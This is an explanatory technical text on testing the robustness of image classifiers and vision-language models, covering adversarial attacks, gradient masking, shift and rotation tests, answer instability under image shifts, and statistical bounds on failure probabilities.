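The leaders are also accurate on undisturbed images, but this is not typical of robust networks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 robust networks in this ranking averaged 87.49% accuracy on undisturbed images. That was 7.59 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, where a comparison was possible.

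### What an attack can prove

A successful attack proves that a failing perturbation exists, provided that every pixel change is within the limit. If the real system receives pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the engineer should round the altered image before running the network on it, because rounding can undo a failure.

An attack can fail to find a perturbation that causes a misclassification even when one exists, so accuracy under attack, $A$, is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, $W$. The gap $A - W$ is the share of test images that have such a perturbation but for which the attack found none. Adding another attack can lower $A$ or leave it unchanged, but attack results alone cannot show how much of the gap remains.

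In a small demonstration in RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues attack a network that classifies 46 of 50 undisturbed images correctly. A basic PGD attack leaves 29 correct, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, and adding the other loss leaves 26. The basic attack therefore missed failures on at least three images. The differences can be much larger. One network in the PRBench study scored 33% under one attack and 0% under a stronger one.

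Only a proof can set a lower limit on a network's accuracy under the worst perturbation. One network in the RobustBench ranking has an accuracy under attack of 32.64% and a proved accuracy of 32.24%, so a stronger attack could succeed on at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images. But the network is only 44.73% accurate on undisturbed images.

### Gradient masking

Some networks defeat gradient attacks without being robust, because the gradient does not lead the attack towards failures that exist. This is called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a larger change within the ball can still move the pixel to the next level and cause a failure.

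Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs that were accepted at that year's ICLR conference. Seven masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two used adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each kind of masking. When a processing step such as rounding gave no usable gradient, they ran the real network forwards but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can be "output equals input". Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When the gradient vanished or exploded in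 a very long computation, they rewrote the search using different variables.

These are adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that by 2020 researchers proposing defences often tried adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr and others still broke thirteen defences in one study that year. They count over thirty published defences that later work has shown to be ineffective.

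Gradients can also mislead an attack without being masked. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how this can happen when a loss compares two scores. If one score's gradient is much larger than the other's, it dominates the direction of each step, and the attack may miss a perturbation that would have caused a failure.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

A simple construction can defeat AutoAttack, which was meant to give reliable results without adaptation. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network, or front end, before an existing classifier and trained only the front end, very gently, for at most one pass through the training images. The front end hardly changed the images, and nothing in its design should have blocked gradients. They also built ensembles of three networks, with one picked at random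 for each run.

The table shows the percentage of 500 sampled CIFAR-10 images that were still classified correctly. The adapted attack uses BPDA to bypass the front end.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | 1 | not needed |
| One ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three ResNet-18s, chosen at random | 92 | 2 | 76 | not needed |
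| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice weakens Square Attack by constantly changing the outputs, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Together, the two defenses defeat both kinds of attack, even though the networks have almost no robustness.

When Boytsov and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers in the ensemble, its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's methods. They then computed perturbations for the classifiers without the front ends and applied them to the full ensemble, which lowered its accuracy to 18.2%. The 99% confidence interval for the first figure was only ±2.5 points because it doesn't account for failures that the attack missed.

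Boytsov and colleagues designed these networks to study masking, and RobustBench's maintainers would not accept the ensembles. The maintainers require networks to have mostly nonzero gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because they believe a fixed attack usually estimates robustness accurately under these restrictions. They also invite adaptive attacks and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

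Even under those rules, adapting the attack to the network can change the ranking. MeanSparse, a network that suppresses small variations in its internal values, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack using BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack scores, names it the most robust. The score of a network built around a differential equation fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when RobustBench added perturbations computed on a related network.

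For most entries, the best known accuracy is the same as the AutoAttack score. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for entries that researchers have tested with stronger attacks.

Adapting an attack takes expert time, so researchers have begun to automate it. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents each defence's paper and code and asked them to write a program that breaks it. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

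*Auto-ART* (2026) automatically screens a network for signs of gradient masking before running the main attacks, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results. It also tests the network under several measures of perturbation size, since a network that resists perturbations limited by one measure may not resist those limited by another.

AutoAttack remains the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside the worst result for each image from several simpler attacks. Not every paper runs it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. A difference that small between two papers may therefore reflect only how each ran the attack.

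### Checking an unsuccessful attack

The simplest way to check whether an attack was too weak is to rerun it with more steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original search stopped too early. If accuracy levels off, the search has converged, but perhaps not to the worst perturbation. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. More steps also do little against masking. In Boytsov and colleagues' experiment, the front end withstood 50 steps from each of five starting points.

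An engineer learns more by changing the attack than by running it for more steps. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that if a network is robust, its accuracy should not drop much under a stronger attack. A large drop shows that the weaker attack gave a misleading result. It is also suspicious if single-step FGSM beats PGD, because this suggests that PGD's longer search is getting stuck.

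An attack can be checked at a large $\varepsilon$, where the highest accuracy a network could keep is known. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network without randomness gives that grey image a single answer, which can be right for at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, since its ten classes are equally common. If accuracy under attack stays above 10%, the attack has certainly missed failures. Boytsov and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 1, where any image can become any other, and the accuracy of their networks with front ends still did not fall to zero. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack may find the many failures in a large ball but miss the few in a small one.

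Comparing a white-box attack with a black-box attack can reveal misleading gradients, because the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. For an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov and colleagues found the expected order, with 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimates gradients from outputs alone. For an adversarially trained network with a front end, accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks but 41.0% when Square Attack was added, a clear sign of gradient masking. Random sampling can also reveal masking if it finds failures where PGD finds none. But when both kinds of attack fail, as they did on the ensembles, the comparison cannot reveal the problem.

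Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking and cautioned that they might not cover every case:

- one-step attacks do better than longer ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed;
- random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger $\varepsilon$ does not make the attack more successful.

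Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence against masking. They argue that this evidence is not conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

An engineer can also test an attack by planting a weakness and seeing whether the attack finds it. One way is to pick a perturbation in the ball and retrain only the network's last layer, so that the altered network classifies the original image correctly but fails on the perturbed one. Because the altered network is known to fail somewhere in the ball, an attack that finds no failure is too weak for that network. The earlier layers are unchanged, so the test can reveal masking in them even when black-box attacks also fail. Finding the planted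 failure is less informative, because it may be easier to find than the failures the network already had.

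## Translated and rotated images as test faults

A pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072 values. A shift or rotation moves all the pixels together, so three numbers describe it completely: the horizontal shift, the vertical shift and the angle. Engineers can therefore test many of the possible movements directly, and sometimes all of them. But they also have to choose how to draw the moved image, and that choice can itself cause failures.

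### Moving an image

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the image about its centre by an angle $\theta$ and then shift it by $\delta_u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta_v$ pixels vertically. A pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta_u \\ \delta_v \end{pmatrix}.$$

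Rotating an image by 30 degrees around its centre moves a pixel at (10, 0) to about (8.7, 5.0), and a horizontal shift of three pixels then moves it to (11.7, 5.0). The farther a pixel is from the centre, the farther rotation moves it. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 30-degree rotation moves a corner pixel by about 11 pixels.

A position such as 11.7 falls between two pixels, so the program must estimate brightness by interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the matching point in the original. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point, with more weight on the closer ones. This blurs the image. If a row alternates between black (0) and white (255), a half-pixel shift averages each neighbouring pair and turns the whole row a uniform grey (127.5). A network that relied on those stripes would then fail because they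 had disappeared, not because they had moved. Whole-pixel shifts cause no blur because they copy the values unchanged.

Translating or rotating an image also leaves part of the frame empty, and the program must fill it. Engstrom and colleagues used black pixels. If a CIFAR-10 image moves three pixels both sideways and vertically, black covers 183 of its 1,024 pixels, or 18%. The network may react to this border, which may never have appeared in its training data. Mirroring the picture at its edge avoids the black strip but duplicates whatever is there. A cyclic shift brings the pixels that leave on one side back in on the other. This keeps every pixel but joins opposite edges of the image, so a vertical shift can put a strip of road above the sky.

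Translating an image moves part of it out of the frame, unless the shift is cyclic, and the missing part may be what identified the object. The closest imitation of a moving camera is to crop the test image from a larger photograph and move the crop window. Some content is still lost on one side, but real content from the photograph enters on the other. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) do this in *Alias-Free ViT* with a 224-pixel window inside a 256-pixel image.

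An engineer can check whether the movement or one of these side effects causes a failure by applying the side effect alone. If the network also fails when the same strip of the unshifted image is blacked out, the shift may not be the cause.

### Why position affects the answer

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If the image moves one pixel to the right, so does the output of the first filters. The final answer may still change, because most networks also shrink their intermediate results by pooling, which replaces each small group of neighbouring values with one value, or by striding, which computes only every second or fourth value.

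Suppose a filter produces the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the next layer keeps the larger value in each pair. The result is 0, 5, 0, 0, which averages 1.25. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0. The two fives fall in different pairs, so the result is 0, 5, 5, 0 and the average doubles to 2.5. After a shift of one more pixel, both fives are in the same pair again and the average returns to 1.25.

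This is a form of aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, so the result depends on where they fall. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, demonstrated it with the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained small networks with pools two, three and four pixels wide. As the digits moved, accuracy fell and recovered repeatedly, with peaks one pool width apart. A test that used only shifts of an even number of pixels would therefore miss the worst failures of a network with two-pixel pools.

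Blurring the values before discarding some of them reduces aliasing, because it removes detail that the remaining samples can't represent. The activation functions between layers can bring fine detail back. ReLU, for instance, puts a sharp corner in a smooth curve wherever the curve crosses zero. This added detail mainly affects shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

Some older networks also end in layers with a separate weight for each position. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced such layers in VGG-16, a widely used network, with averages over the whole image. The average loss of accuracy over shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from nine percentage points to five or six, depending on where they put the averages. They attribute the remaining regular variation to pooling.

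Vision transformers have a different problem because they cut the image into fixed square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If the image moves by one pixel, every patch loses a line of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all 196 inputs change. A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves the old contents unchanged into neighbouring patches, but many transformers also add numbers that mark each patch's position, so the same contents are now combined with different position numbers.

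A network can still learn from its training images to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in the training set. They found that one imperceptible change, the same for every image, fooled modern networks 30% of the time. This rules out full invariance but is weaker evidence against partial invariance, because their test shrank each image and placed it inside a larger one, a format the networks had not seen in training.

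### 775 versions of every image

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much small rotations and shifts reduce the accuracy of networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

They compared four ways of choosing a movement. The first drew one at random. The second drew ten at random and kept the worst. The third started from a random movement and followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps, as PGD does, but adjusted the two shifts and the angle instead of the pixels. The fourth tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every combination.

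The table gives the percentage of test images that ordinarily trained networks classified correctly:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random movement | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of ten random movements | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 9,262 of the 10,000 test images correctly without translation or rotation, but only 280 of them correctly at every setting of the grid. A test with a single random movement would have given an accuracy of 61%. That is a fair estimate for a camera that moves at random within these limits, but it is far above the worst-case accuracy of 2.8%.

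Shifts alone do much less damage than shifts and rotations together:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random shift | 98.61 | 88.54 | 73.24 |
| Worst shift in the grid | 89.80 | 66.17 | 60.42 |
| One random rotation | 95.68 | 75.36 | 67.90 |
| Worst rotation in the grid | 70.98 | 24.71 | 44.98 |

Rotation is a stronger fault than translation on all three datasets, partly because their limits are not equivalent. A 30-degree rotation moves the edges of a CIFAR-10 image much further than a three-pixel shift does, and every nonzero angle also requires interpolation. Combining shifts and rotations caused failures on many images that were classified correctly under either alone. For MNIST, at least 60% of the test images stayed correct under every shift and every rotation separately, but only 26% stayed correct under every combination.

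Black borders and lost content could explain some of these failures, so Engstrom and colleagues added enough black space around the images to keep the whole picture in view, and trained new networks on them. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the full grid of shifts and rotations was still only 6.55%. They concluded that cropping was not the cause, which is right for the combined test, but the results for shifts alone are mixed. Under the worst shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.17% for the original network on cropped images to 83.38% for the new network on padded ones, while on ImageNet it fell from 60.42% to 28.03%. Both the networks and the borders differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either. They do show that two laboratories could report very different accuracies for the same range of shifts because they treated the edges differently.

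Networks trained on images with black-filled borders lost significant accuracy when tested on images with mirrored borders, and vice versa. Training on a mix of both largely removed the problem.

### Why following the gradient works badly

On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search caused slightly fewer misclassifications than one random translation and rotation. Trying ten random ones found far more failures, without needing access to the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues had found that searches for pixel changes ended at similar losses from different starting points, but this did not hold for translations and rotations.

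Engstrom and colleagues plotted how the loss for a few images changed with the shift and angle. The plots had many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. A search over thousands of pixel values can usually find another direction that increases the loss, but a search over three parameters has few other directions to try. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the search has no slope to follow.

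*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) confirmed this weakness of gradient search on networks trained to resist movement. One CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 88.84% under gradient search but only 64.26% on the grid of 775 movements. An engineer who relied on gradient search would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 24 points. Gradient search was still useful in training, where speed matters more than finding the worst case. The paper's most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 78.93% accuracy on the grid, was trained on movements found by a five-step gradient search.

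Given these results, an engineer testing shifts and rotations should start with a grid search. This differs from the usual advice for pixel attacks, which is to start with a gradient-guided search and use random sampling as a check on it.

### Networks trained against pixel attacks

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training against pixel changes. The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.65% of unmoved digits correctly, but it classified only 1.20% correctly at all settings of the grid, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network. Shifts caused nearly all the extra loss of accuracy. Under the worst shift alone, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 34.13% and the ordinary network's was 89.80%. Under the worst rotation alone, their accuracies were about equal, at 72.03% and 70.98% respectively.

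For this network, training against one kind of perturbation went with much lower robustness to another. The digits were still readable, since a network trained on randomly shifted and rotated digits reached 95.79% on the same grid. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel attacks made little difference, with grid accuracy of 6.02% compared with 2.80% for ordinary training. Improving pixel robustness may therefore leave robustness to movement unchanged or reduce it, and an engineer cannot tell which from a model's high place in a ranking such as RobustBench.

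Attacks that both changed pixels and moved the image lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the two separate effects. A system that faces both needs to be tested on them together, since separate tests would miss images that fail only when both occur.

Training on shifted and rotated images helps, but how much depends on the dataset. Adding random shifts and rotations to training raised grid accuracy to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.42% to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised it further, to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet.

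Yang and colleagues found that networks built to handle rotations or shifts were not necessarily robust to them. One design that handles shifts, mirror images and quarter turns scored 16.85% on the CIFAR-10 grid, compared with 9.52% for a standard network. Adding random rotations to the design's training raised its score to 71.64%. The design handles quarter turns exactly, but the test used angles of up to 30 degrees.

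Making a network robust to movement also seems to reduce its ordinary accuracy less than making it robust to pixel changes. Yang and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network with unlimited data need not lose any ordinary accuracy if moving an image never changes its correct label. In practice, their robust networks became slightly more accurate on undisturbed house numbers from SVHN, while most of those for CIFAR-10 lost a percentage point or two.

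### Whole pixels and fractions

Running the network on all 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels requires no knowledge of how the network works, and it is as conclusive as a formal proof if the network uses no randomness. The result holds only for the chosen method of filling the edges. A limit of $n$ pixels gives $(2n+1)^2$ shifts, so the 24-pixel limit for ImageNet would take 2,401 runs per image, which is slow but possible.

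Engstrom and colleagues' grid combines horizontal and vertical shifts of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. Only nine of the 25 combinations are whole-pixel shifts, and the other 16 need interpolation. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of 66.17% could be higher than the accuracy under all 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, because the grid leaves out 40 of them. It could also be lower, because some images may fail only when interpolation blurs them.

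Fractional shifts and rotation angles vary continuously, so a grid tests only a sample of them. A classifier can be correct at two neighbouring settings and wrong in between. Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles at which a classifier got each of 50 ImageNet photographs wrong, and these angles often formed several separate ranges. Grid accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as accuracy under attack is for pixel changes, and only a proof can rule out errors between grid points.

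Testing on a finer grid helps estimate how many failures a coarse one misses. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of settings from 775 to 7,500 for nine networks they had trained to resist translation and rotation, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points. These drops are reassuringly small for a nearly tenfold increase, but the networks that lost most were among the less robust, and they did not repeat the comparison for networks with ordinary training, which fail much more often.

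### How the grid changes the verdict

Michaeli and Soudry compared three versions of XCiT, a vision transformer that also contains convolutional layers. One was the original. Another used adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which decides which values to keep from their content and not their position, so that the selection moves with the image. This guarantees the same answer after any cyclic shift by whole pixels. The third was their own alias-free network, which filters out detail that would cause aliasing and uses a form of attention that treats shifted images alike. (Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches.)

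They tested each network on ImageNet with two grids of cyclic shifts. The figures are the percentages of images that stayed correct at every setting:

| Network | No shift | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
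| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

In the first row, the original network does better on half-pixel shifts than on whole-pixel shifts, but this may be simply because the image moves less far. Each grid has 13 values in each direction, or 169 shifts, but the whole-pixel grid runs from −6 to 6 pixels and the half-pixel grid only from −3 to 3.

The choice of grid matters most for APS. On whole-pixel shifts, XCiT-Small with APS loses no accuracy and ties with the alias-free version, but on half-pixel shifts it falls three points behind. An engineer who tested only whole-pixel shifts would find no failures caused by shifting, but this result would not hold for a real camera, which does not move in whole pixels.

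Even the half-pixel grid is an easy test for this network. Whole-pixel shifts do not change the output of APS, so the grid's 169 settings amount to only four different cases: no fractional shift, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel vertically, or both. Michaeli and Soudry expect accuracy to drop further under other fractional shifts.

The type of shift can also change how the networks rank. When Michaeli and Soudry moved the window inside a larger photograph, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other network they tried. But with bilinear shifts of up to one pixel, it did better than the original XCiT and two other transformers with built-in ways of handling position. The alias-free network did best in both tests, but took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original XCiT.

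Results for cyclic shifts do not carry over to realistic ones either. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that 11% of the time, a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool networks built to withstand cyclic shifts. They also tested large general-purpose image models, including a version of OpenCLIP trained on about two billion images. For around 40% of test images, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the model's internal description of the image, so a very large training set had not solved the problem.

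### Vision-language models

Many current systems answer questions about an image instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested whether shifting the image slightly changes these systems' answers. They made eight copies of each image, shifted cyclically left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, and asked the same question about each copy. The questions allowed only short answers, such as "yes" or "B", and they generally turned off random sampling so that repeated runs would give the same answer.

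GPT-4o's answer changed on 8% of all shifted copies, and 19% of the original images had at least one copy on which the answer changed. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. These rates are for the first 560 images of the NaturalBench test. Five smaller models with public weights had rates of 4–8% and 11–24% on the full test.

The first figure estimates the chance that a randomly chosen shift changes the answer. The second estimates how often someone free to choose among the eight shifts could change it. The changes were concentrated in 19% of the images, where an average of about 42% of the shifts, or three to four of the eight, changed GPT-4o's answer. No shift changed its answer on the other 81%. The 19% is a minimum for shifts of up to 16 pixels, since the test used only multiples of four pixels and no vertical shifts.

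For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smaller models, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of object-counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. The model's accuracy on NaturalBench was 79% overall and 88% on images where no visual change altered its answer, so a changed answer also suggests that the original may be wrong.

Rotations are harder to interpret than translations because turning a picture can change the correct answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated each image by 30 degrees in both directions, and GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the copies and 15% of the images. When they separated out the questions that depend on orientation, answers to the remaining questions still changed for a considerable number of images. Recognising the rotation itself is a different ability. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and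 colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise quarter turns.

Shifting an image can also correct a model's wrong answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two measures to Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but small model, and found that shifts changed 6.2% of answers and affected 16.8% of images. In one set of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed nearly all the instability.

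Wani and colleagues found that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They measured the share of images on which at least one of several changes, including shifts, rotations and misleading text, altered the model's answer. This share was 38% for Qwen3-VL with two billion parameters and 40% with eight billion. For Gemma 3, it rose from 47% with four billion parameters to 67% with 12 billion, even though the larger model was more accurate.

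Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the figures for those two do not describe the best systems now in use. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested two of their successors, but with slight changes in exposure instead of movement. On physics questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-5.5 changed 9.6% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 changed 21.7%, although both were more than 90% accurate on the original images. These newer models still give unstable answers, but the rates do not measure the effect of shifts, because a change in brightness moves no pixels across patch boundaries. If a model samples its answers at random, a test of shifts would also need repeated runs on the unmoved image to measure how often answers change when the image does not.

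## Estimating a failure probability by random sampling

An engineer can run a network on all 49 whole-pixel shifts and count the failures, but the pixel ball contains too many images to test them all. Instead, the engineer can draw perturbations at random, run the network on each, and use the fraction that fail as an estimate of the failure probability $p(x)$. This is simple to do, but it is harder to specify what the probability refers to and to work out how far the estimate could be from the true value.

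### Set, distribution and definition of failure

The failure probability depends on three choices as well as on the network. Take again the linear network with three pixel values, whose margin is $0.08 + 0.5\,\delta_1 - 0.3\,\delta_2 + 0.2\,\delta_3$. With uniform draws and a limit of 0.1 on each change, it fails about once in 180 draws. Changing one choice at a time gives very different results:

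| Test | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform draws, limit of 0.1, negative margin counts as failure | 0.56% |
| Limit of 0.12 | 2.6% |
| Limit of 0.07 | 0% |
| Every value moves by the full 0.1, up or down at random | 12.5% |
| Any margin below 0.01 counts as failure | 1.9% |

In the fourth test, the perturbations still come from the original ball, but the distribution favours its corners, where the worst perturbation lies. The choice of distribution also affects results for real networks. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 62% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 44% under Gaussian noise with the same limit.

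Webb and colleagues leave the definition of failure to the engineer, who writes a function that measures how badly the network is doing. For a car, that function could ignore confusion between buses and lorries and count only missed pedestrians. The perturbation distribution can be harder to choose, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for when it is unknown.

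The same quantity has several names. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it probabilistic vulnerability, and Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call it adversarial density in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*.

### Two measures for a test set

There are two common ways to summarise the failure probabilities of $N$ test images. One is average probabilistic robustness,

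$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i).$$

The other, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes, is the share of images whose failure probability is at most some threshold $\rho$.

Suppose network C fails on 2% of perturbations of every image. Network D never fails on 95 out of 100 images but fails on 80% of perturbations of the other five. The average failure probability is 2% for C and 4% for D, so C has the higher average robustness. If an image passes when its failure probability is at most 1%, none of C's images pass and 95% of D's do. Raising the threshold to 5% puts C ahead again, because all of its images then pass and D's share stays at 95%.

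The better measure depends on the use. If a car photographs each road sign many times, C will read every sign correctly in nearly every frame, while D will keep misreading the same few signs. The average is the better guide to the total number of failures, but it can be low even when the network nearly always fails on a small group of images.

When $\rho = 0$, the second measure is nearly the same as worst-case accuracy. The two are identical for 49 equally likely shifts, because a single failing shift gives an image a failure probability of 1/49, which is above $\rho$. They can differ for a continuous set of perturbations, where a failing perturbation can exist but have probability zero.

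Both measures also depend on which images the engineer includes. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. Among the rest, 98.0% passed a 1% threshold for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary one. But the adversarially trained network was only 83.8% accurate on unperturbed images, while the ordinary one was 94.9% accurate. If every originally misclassified image counts as a failure, the share that passes falls to about 82% for the adversarially trained network and 85% for the ordinary one.

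### When no draw fails

If each draw fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% upper bound, the engineer finds the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $p$ were larger than the upper bound, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 in the approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean draws, the upper bound is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound takes about 4,600 clean draws.

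The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. It holds only if the draws are independent, their number is fixed in advance, and the perturbation distribution stays the same throughout.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. They warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

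The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule can make a side effect that nobody observed look more common than it is. Similarly, 3,000 clean draws give a bound of 0.1% whether the network never fails or fails once in 100,000 draws. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion clean draws, so engineers use other methods for very rare failures.

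### When some draws fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If $k$ of $n$ draws fail, the upper bound $p_U$ is the probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

With $k = 0$, this is the formula above. For larger $k$, the upper bound is a quantile of a beta distribution, which a computer can calculate. For 3,000 draws, the bound is 0.10% with no failures, 0.16% with one, 0.26% with three and 0.56% with ten.

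A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For three failures in 3,000 draws, it runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, around an estimate of 0.1%. For no failures, it runs from zero to 0.12%. Software often gives the two-sided interval by default, so an engineer who needs only an upper bound should select the one-sided version.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval over the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed failure rate. For many values of the true failure probability $p$, the textbook interval contains $p$ less than 95% of the time, partly because its width is zero when no draw fails. If $p$ is one in 3,000, no draw fails in 37% of samples of 3,000 draws.

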